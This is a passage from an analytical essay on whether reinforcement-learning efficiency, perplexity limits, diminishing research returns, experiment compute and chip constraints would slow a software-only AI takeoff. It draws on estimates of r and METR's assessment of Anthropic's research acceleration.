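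Attempts can also take many tokens. The first version of DeepSeek-R1, an open reasoning model, used about 12,000 tokens on each problem from a mathematics contest, and a later version used 23,000. Ord guesses that a software task that takes a person an hour and a half would take a million tokens. Pretraining's three bits per token is three million times more than one bit per million tokens. If only 1% of attempts passed, it would be nearly 40 million times more.

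Yet reinforcement learning had plainly worked. Ord's explanation was that it teaches narrow skills in great depth. For example, DeepMind trained an agent that was superhuman at Go but couldn't have played noughts and crosses. Ord expected models that relied more on reinforcement learning to keep improving at the tasks their developers chose, but to show fewer surprising new abilities elsewhere.

Ord's follow-up, *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, used benchmark data from OpenAI's reasoning models to estimate how much extra training would match the gain from letting a model think for longer. Increasing reinforcement learning about 10,000-fold gave the same improvement as a hundredfold increase in the computing used to run the model. Developers had managed such increases only because they started from so little, and Ord thought further increases of that size would soon be impractical.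 Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) objects that there is little data on how reinforcement learning scales and that the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls quickly.

The shortage of information can't fully explain such poor returns. If learning each bit took a million times as much computing, reaching any given level of ability would also take a million times as much, but each further tenfold increase in computing would bring the same gain as before. The returns worsen only if the information per token keeps falling during training, as it does when attempts get longer.

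Developers can also give the model more feedback per attempt. If a program has to pass 100 tests and the model learns how many the program passed, one attempt can provide up to 6.7 bits. AlphaZero got feedback on every move because it compared its first guess with the result of a longer search. Ord allowed for partial credit but doubted that a model could extract more than a few useful bits from a single score.

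A pretrained model may need very few bits because it already has most of the relevant knowledge. Choosing the best of a million ways to approach a problem takes only 20 bits. John Schulman and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, tested something close to this in 2025. They gave an 8-billion-parameter model about 10,000 mathematics problems and let it try each one 32 times, which provides at most one bit per attempt, or about 320,000 bits in total. Adjusting about three million added parameters worked as well as adjusting all eight billion. At 3.6 bits each, three million parameters can store more than 30 times the information the rewards could provide. Ord accepted that bits differ in value. Knowing whether an attempt succeeded is nearly always useful for the task, but the exact wording of a hasty comment on a discussion board hardly ever is.

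OpenAI's o3 shows how much those few bits can add. It had about the same pretraining loss as GPT-4o but scored 149 on a capability index where GPT-4o scored 127. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of the gain to reinforcement learning. This shows that a low information rate is compatible with fast progress on the subjects that developers train for, and AI research is likely to be one of them. It doesn't refute Ord's worry about breadth, because indexes of this kind mostly cover those same subjects.

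### Learning without new data

It is hard to see where the information comes from when a model learns from its own attempts. AlphaZero turned the rules of chess, which fit on a page, into a large network that plays better than any person. Yet in standard information theory, a fixed calculation can't add information to its input.

Finzi and colleagues resolve the puzzle by taking the learner's computing power into account. They define a quantity called epiplexity, which Takahashi and Hayashi write in a compact form. A learner describes its data in two parts, first a model and then whatever the model fails to predict:

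total length = bits for the model + bits for the data, given the model

Epiplexity is the length of the model that makes this total shortest, among the models the learner has enough computing power to use. The rest of the total measures what looks random to that learner. For a million tosses of a coin that lands heads 90% of the time, the model is little more than the number 90%, and about 469,000 bits remain unexplained. Pictures of animals have high epiplexity because a learner can find many reusable patterns in them. Shuffling the pixels destroys those patterns and leaves only noise.

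Conway's Game of Life shows how calculation can create structure to learn. Cells on a grid live or die according to a few fixed rules. A learner with unlimited computing power could predict everything exactly by running the rules, so its model would be very short. A learner that can't simulate every step does better to learn which shapes travel across the grid and what happens when they collide. That learner's model can be longer than the program that produced the data.

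Chess works in much the same way, because computing the best move directly from the rules is infeasible. Self-play does some of this computation and stores the results as patterns that apply to new positions. Synthetic data can do the same for a language model, for example when a program checks the model's solutions to mathematics problems and keeps the correct ones for training. Even training a model to imitate another of the same design can help. When Kim and colleagues did this with a 300-million-parameter model, the loss fell.

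A rough way to measure epiplexity is to plot the loss during training and take the area between the curve and its final level. If the loss falls steadily from 10 bits per token to 3 over a billion tokens, the area is 3.5 billion bits. Random data produce a flat curve, so the area is zero. Finzi and colleagues found that higher epiplexity went with better performance on unfamiliar kinds of data, and they use it to explain why training on text transfers more broadly than training on images. The order of the data matters too. Language models learn English better from left to right than backwards, though in standard information theory both directions contain the same information. But epiplexity counts every pattern a model learns, useful or not, so a high value doesn't guarantee success at any particular task.

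Self-generated data work best where something reliable can check the answers, such as the rules of a game, a proof checker or software tests. Self-play cannot show how many patients a new drug saves. Machine learning research is closer to chess in this respect, because its experiments are programs. In a software-only takeoff, AI systems could therefore generate much of their own data as long as they had enough chips.

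### Perplexity as a speed limit

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that perplexity be used as a measure for limiting AI. He regards pretraining as building a compressor. Predictable tokens can have short codes, so a model that predicts text well can also compress it well. Under his proposal, developers would agree on common limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and would not cross a limit until they had reached a set milestone in understanding and monitoring AI.

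OpenAI also published the loss of 13 of its models on internal code that it had kept out of their training. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) found in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that this loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. The newer rate cuts perplexity by about 14% a year. The loss changed little for most of the earlier period. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, scored about the same, and concludes that nearly all of OpenAI's progress between those models came after pretraining.

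Ord suspected that measuring loss on code had distorted OpenAI's curve, since newer models train on more code. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, found that open models' perplexities on code, on web text and on a mixture of other material were strongly correlated. The choice of code therefore probably matters little, though OpenAI's test set was small.

Kaplan replied in December with Anthropic's own loss curve. He called loss an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining, but thought it had serious drawbacks as the basis for a limit, mainly because it doesn't reflect reinforcement learning at all. According to 新浪财经's *预训练损失为啥防不住强化学习带来的AI失对齐风险呢？* (2026), GPT-4.5 had a loss of 0.876, lower than o3's 0.90, but scored 137 on Anthropic's capability index against o3's 149. A limit set between those two losses would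 have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the stronger model. Claude Sonnet's score rose from 130 to 140 between versions 3.5 and 3.7 with almost no change in loss. A limit would also push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment problems.

Ivanov estimated how fast AI would keep improving if perplexity could fall no further. Across 19 open reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, scores on Epoch AI's capability index rose by 6.9 points a year among models with the same perplexity, while the best open models improved by 13.3 points a year. If the same ratio held for the leading companies' models, which Ivanov considers far from certain, such a limit would at most halve the speed of progress.

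In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) think that current pretrained models may already be good enough for later training alone to produce a superhuman AI researcher. They also worry that companies could cheat on a perplexity limit. A model that never wrote the letter Z would have infinite perplexity but could still be extremely capable, and subtler tricks would be harder to detect. Better algorithms would also accumulate unused under the agreement, and any company that broke it could use them. Despite these concerns, they favour the proposal as one part of a wider set of limits.

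Perplexity has a floor because no model can predict some of what people write, such as the result of a coin toss, better than chance. Nobody knows where that floor is for ordinary text or code, and a curve that levels off doesn't show it. The 3.43 that Kim and colleagues fitted looked like a floor until an ensemble went below it.

A model whose loss is near the floor could still become much more capable, because average loss gives every token equal weight. Suppose one token in a 10,000-token document depends on solving a hard problem. A model that learns to solve it, raising the token's probability from 1% to 90%, lowers its average loss on the document by only 0.00045. Before 2026, OpenAI reduced its models' average loss by about that much each week.

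Predicting text can also be much harder than writing it. Someone can multiply two large primes and write down the product followed by the primes, but a model that predicts the primes has to factor the product. No known method on ordinary computers could do that in a reasonable time for primes of a few hundred digits. The product determines the primes, so their digits add almost nothing to the floor, and a model that reached the floor would be far better at factoring than the person who wrote the text.

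## Whether limits slow a takeoff before it reaches them

A takeoff could slow long before reaching a physical limit, because each improvement tends to take more research than the last. A software-only takeoff keeps accelerating only if AI gets better at research faster than the remaining improvements get harder to find.

### Doubling research and doubling software

AI forecasters have borrowed economists' standard model of this race. Its key number, r, is how many times software efficiency doubles when total research to date doubles. Software efficiency means how much useful work an AI does with a given amount of computing. Doubling the research makes software four times as efficient if r is 2, but only about 1.4 times as efficient if r is 0.5.

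Companies normally increase research by hiring people. In a software-only takeoff, AIs do the research on a fixed stock of chips, and the number of AI researchers grows only because each one needs less computing. When efficiency doubles, the same chips can run twice as many. If twice as many researchers do twice as much useful work,

time for the next doubling = time for the last doubling × 2^(1/r − 1)

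Each doubling of software takes 2^(1/r) times as much research as the one before, but twice as many researchers are working on it. When r is exactly 1, the two effects cancel and software doubles at regular intervals. When r is 0.8, each doubling takes 19% longer than the last, so progress slows even with every chip in use. When r is 1.5, each doubling takes about a fifth less time than the last. Infinitely many doublings would then take less than five times as long as the first, which is impossible in practice, so the model must include a ceiling.

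### Estimates of r

Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*, compared how fast algorithms had improved in several fields with how fast research on them had grown. They concluded that the feedback loop could overcome diminishing returns. Davidson and Houlden later used a central value of 1.2 for the ratio of these two growth rates, based on computer vision. They guessed that a software-only takeoff had about a 60% chance of compressing more than three years of AI progress into less than one, and about a 20% chance of compressing more than ten.

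The newest estimate comes from Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*. The computing that AI needs for a given level of performance has been falling about 2.5-fold a year, while staff at the leading companies have been growing about 2.4-fold. Each doubling of research therefore makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient, which gives an r of 1.07. Tadepalli compares this with the earlier figures, including one by Erdil and colleagues for computer chess and two by Ho and Whitfill:

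| Estimate | Field | Central value of r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eth and Davidson | Several | None given | 1 to 4 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 |
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |
| Tadepalli | Recent AI models | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |

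Most of the ranges include 1, so the evidence can't settle whether a software-only takeoff would accelerate.

Tadepalli adds a second condition, that AI must take over new tasks quickly, because more efficient AI researchers help less and less if people still have to do some essential tasks. He tracks this by the length of task that AI can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long a skilled person would need. Since 2023 that length has doubled about every 131 days. On his assumptions about how research work divides into short and long tasks, each doubling automates about 60% of the work that only people could do before. Taking over more tasks isn't enough on its own, because without gains in efficiency it only spreads the same chips over more work.

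Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations with different values for the uncertain inputs. In 49% of them, AI met both conditions for an accelerating takeoff: it took over tasks fast enough, and its efficiency improved fast enough. He warns that this isn't the probability of a takeoff, because he chose the inputs to span the published evidence. In another 37%, AI took over tasks fast enough but its efficiency improved too slowly. The rate of efficiency improvement made the largest difference to the results. Takeoff accelerated in none of the fifth of simulations with the slowest rates and in 85% of the fifth with the fastest. Published estimates of this rate differ by a factor of ten.

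### Adding a ceiling

Tadepalli's model has no ceiling, because r stays constant as software improves. Suppose instead that r falls by the same amount with each order of magnitude of improvement, reaching zero when no improvement is left. The calculations below are a simple illustration of this case and don't come from any of these papers.

If r starts at 1.5, it falls to 1 when software has used up a third of its room for improvement. With 12 orders of magnitude left, Forethought's original midpoint, progress accelerates for the first four and slows for the other eight. With three left, it accelerates for only one. Multiplying together the changes in pace up to that point gives

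fastest pace ÷ starting pace = 10^(C × (1 − (1 + ln r) ÷ r))

where C is the number of orders of magnitude left and r is its starting value, which must be above 1.

| r at the start | Fastest pace with 12 orders left | With 6 left | With 3 left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.07 | 1.06 times the starting pace | 1.03 times | 1.02 times |
| 1.2 | 1.5 times | 1.2 times | 1.1 times |
| 1.5 | 5.7 times | 2.4 times | 1.5 times |
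| 2 | 69 times | 8 times | 2.9 times |
| 3 | 4,000 times | 64 times | 8 times |

A takeoff with three orders of magnitude left before the limit and an r of 3 reaches a higher peak than one with 12 left and an r of 1.5. At Tadepalli's central estimate, progress hardly accelerates under any of these ceilings.

A takeoff can still be fast without accelerating, because AI may already have sped up research a great deal by the time it does all of it. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, makes the same point. At 2.5-fold a year, software efficiency doubles about every nine months. Suppose that full automation cuts this to one month. A thousandfold gain, about half as many orders of magnitude as separated GPT-2 from GPT-4, would then take:

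| r at the start | With 12 orders left | With 6 left |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 4.4 years | 16 years |
| 1 | 15 months | 31 months |
| 1.2 | 7 months | 12 months |
| 1.5 | 4.4 months | 5.5 months |
| 2 | 3.0 months | 3.3 months |

At the old pace, the same gain would take seven and a half years. A nearby ceiling causes the longest delay in a takeoff that was already going to be slow. Halving the room for improvement adds about ten days if r starts at 2, but more than eleven years if r starts at 0.8.

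The result also depends on how r falls, which nobody knows. If r stayed at 1.5 until software was close to its limit, the takeoff would accelerate nearly all the way there and then stop abruptly.

### Computing for experiments

AI researchers need chips for experiments as well as for their own thinking. Tadepalli's estimate leaves out the experiments, because all the chips in his model are used to run AI researchers.

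He takes it up in a later essay. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula from Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher:

pace of software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (computing for research)^0.45

If the amount of computing stays fixed, ten times as much labour makes progress 3.5 times as fast, and a hundred times as much makes it 13 times as fast.

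This formula also lowers r. The estimate of 1.07 compares gains in efficiency with growth in staff, but companies were also buying chips for experiments at the time. If the chips increased as fast as the staff, labour accounted for only 55% of the growth in research effort, and only that part would continue in a software-only takeoff. The relevant r would then be 0.55 × 1.07, or about 0.6. It would exceed 1 only if the original estimate were above 1.8, and the only central estimate that high is Ho and Whitfill's for language models.

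One reply is that better software lets each experiment use less computing. If training a small test model takes half as much computing, the same chips can run twice as many tests. But software was also reducing the computing needed for experiments in the past, and this contributed to past progress. Allowing for this effect in both periods raises the corrected r only from about 0.6 to 0.7.

Another reply is that AI researchers could choose better experiments, or run small ones and work out what would happen at a larger scale. The main dispute is whether that is good enough. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) uses data on AI companies to estimate how easily labour can replace computing. In its baseline model the two are strong substitutes, so a takeoff could accelerate without more chips. Its alternative model allows for experiments at the scale of the largest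 current models, which need more computing every year. In that model labour and computing are strong complements, so adding researchers without adding chips achieves almost nothing. The data are limited, particularly on how much computing companies use for research.

The benefits of some algorithms may also appear only at large scale. Davidson thinks progress could slow considerably once training runs stop growing if much of it depends on these algorithms.

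Training a new model from scratch takes months, which is a separate difficulty. Eth and Davidson think there may be ways around this, as there may be for expensive experiments. A developer could use part of each gain in efficiency to shorten the next training run. If software became ten times as efficient, a developer could train an equally good model in ten days instead of a hundred. But the more of the gain a developer uses to shorten the run, the less is left to improve the model.

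### How much AI has sped up research

Until recently, nobody outside the companies could check any of this against a real case. The best public evidence is now METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Staff at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. They concluded that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

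The public evidence comes mainly from Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capability index. Scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, points out that the estimate depends on the method. Other ways of analysing the index give 1.1 to 2.9 times, and including other companies' models gives 1.4.

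METR tentatively guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration. Faster growth in training compute didn't explain it. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the reasoning.

The company's own figures were similar. In August, Anthropic had said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR calculated from figures in the private version of the same report that one of the company's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97. The result surprised some experienced forecasters. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026.

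If AI has doubled the overall pace, it must have sped up the researchers themselves by much more. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works out how much. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment. Her estimate has three steps:

- Better models come from better algorithms and more training compute. If only the algorithms are improving faster, they have to improve two to three times as fast to double the overall pace.
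- Finding better algorithms takes both labour and experiments. If the two matter equally, labour has to speed up by the square of that, or four to nine times.
- Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the speed-up has to keep growing. After several months it might need to be about tenfold.

Anthropic's staff informally estimate their speed-up at about twelvefold. The two figures are surprisingly close, though both are rough. Together with METR's estimate, they suggest that a tenfold increase in research labour has only doubled the pace of progress. Experiments, training compute and harder problems limited the gain, as expected under the moderate version of the bottleneck argument.

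Tadepalli thinks AI caused less of the acceleration. A company whose researchers become more productive has a strong reason to give them more chips for experiments, since otherwise many of their ideas would go untested. Allowing for such an increase reduces AI's share of the acceleration to less than half. METR's finding about training compute doesn't rule this out, because research compute is a separate input. If Tadepalli is right, part of Anthropic's acceleration depended on additional chips, which a software-only takeoff would lack.

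Measures of coding can also mislead. Kwa, a researcher at METR, argued from the growth in Anthropic's code output that AI had probably more than doubled researchers' productivity, though others at METR disagreed. A commenter on his post said that faster coding let their team test more product ideas, but that they found good ones about as often as before.

Davidson concludes that the evidence counts against the most extreme view, that extra research labour hardly helps unless computing also grows faster. The evidence doesn't test the view he finds more plausible, that a shortage of computing would cap progress at several times today's pace. METR saw no sign of a serious bottleneck in the next 12 months, but it wasn't confident, and Anthropic redacted its analysis of several possible bottlenecks. Davidson now considers an accelerating takeoff more likely than he did before, but thinks it "could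 still go either way".

Anthropic also tracks how much of its research Claude leads. According to Tadepalli, the company's researchers sorted its model development into 378 kinds of task, weighted each by the staff time it took, and rated how far AI had automated it. In September 2026, Anthropic estimated that Claude had led 26% of the work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Mowshowitz quotes an extrapolation by Benjamin Todd in which Claude leads the company's research by mid-2027 and nearly fully automates it by the end of that year.

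However, the share of work that AI leads is a poor guide to how much it speeds up research. Even if Claude finished its 26% instantly, people would still need 74% of the original time for the rest, and research would go only 1.35 times as fast. A tenfold speed-up would have to come mostly from AI helping with work that people still lead. Automating 90% of the work would make research at most ten times as fast, and automating 99% would make it at most a hundred times as fast, so automating the last few tasks could speed up research more than automating all the earlier ones.

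### Software alone

Davidson and colleagues distinguish three routes to a takeoff, and each is likely to meet a different constraint first. The Landauer limit does not affect the software-only route, which uses existing chips.

The first constraints on a takeoff will probably be the computing available for experiments and the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. Most central estimates of r are close to 1 before accounting for experiments, and a modest adjustment for experiments lowers most of them below 1. If r is below 1, progress could jump to several times its earlier pace when AI takes over the research, then slow down while most of the room for improvement remains.

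The ceiling on software would be the first limit to slow a takeoff only if r were well above 1 or the ceiling were much lower than it seems. For example, if r started at 2 with three orders of magnitude of improvement left, experiments wouldn't prevent a fast takeoff, but the takeoff would stop accelerating after a 30-fold gain. With six orders of magnitude left, which is a cautious estimate, it would keep accelerating up to a thousandfold gain.

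### Software and better chips

On the second route, AI also designs more efficient chips. Faster thinking would help less here than in software, because chip researchers also need laboratories and test equipment. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) treats research effort as a mix of thinking and physical inputs, weighted 0.7 and 0.3, because labour makes up about 70% of research and development spending. By that formula, a hundredfold increase in thinking would make research 25 times as fast with the same laboratories.

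That formula is optimistic because it assumes that enough thinking can make up for any shortage of equipment. It also covers only the research. Companies still have to build or refit factories, which takes years, so construction time is likely to be the first constraint.

New chips would therefore matter least when software was improving fastest. If r started at 1.5, software could become a thousand times as efficient in about five months, before a factory could deliver many chips designed during the takeoff. If r started at 0.8, the same gain would take more than four years, so better chips could arrive in time to speed it up. They would also relieve the shortage of computing power for experiments.

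Conventional chips can improve by a factor of at most 207, which adds 2.3 orders of magnitude to the total room for improvement. That is a small addition if software can improve by 12 orders of magnitude, but it would nearly double the total if software can improve by only three. The chip limit would probably constrain progress only after several generations of factories.

### All three loops

The third route adds making more chips, robots, factories and power stations. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* calls the result an industrial explosion, a rapid and sustained increase in how fast industry expands. A shortage of chips for experiments is then temporary, because factories keep making more.

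The first constraint is likely to be the time needed to build grid connections, power stations and chip factories. Even a thousandfold increase in AI research would not immediately provide the workers and machines for a construction boom, and the first robots would have to come from existing factories. Once robots could build factories and more robots, the pace of construction would depend on how long a complete set of robots and factories took to copy itself.

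The Landauer limit might eventually constrain AI's growth only if AI came to use all the solar power it could get on Earth. Computing there could then grow only by getting more operations from each joule, until irreversible computers reached the limit. AI would have transformed the world long before that, so the limit would affect how large the AI economy could become, not whether the takeoff happened.
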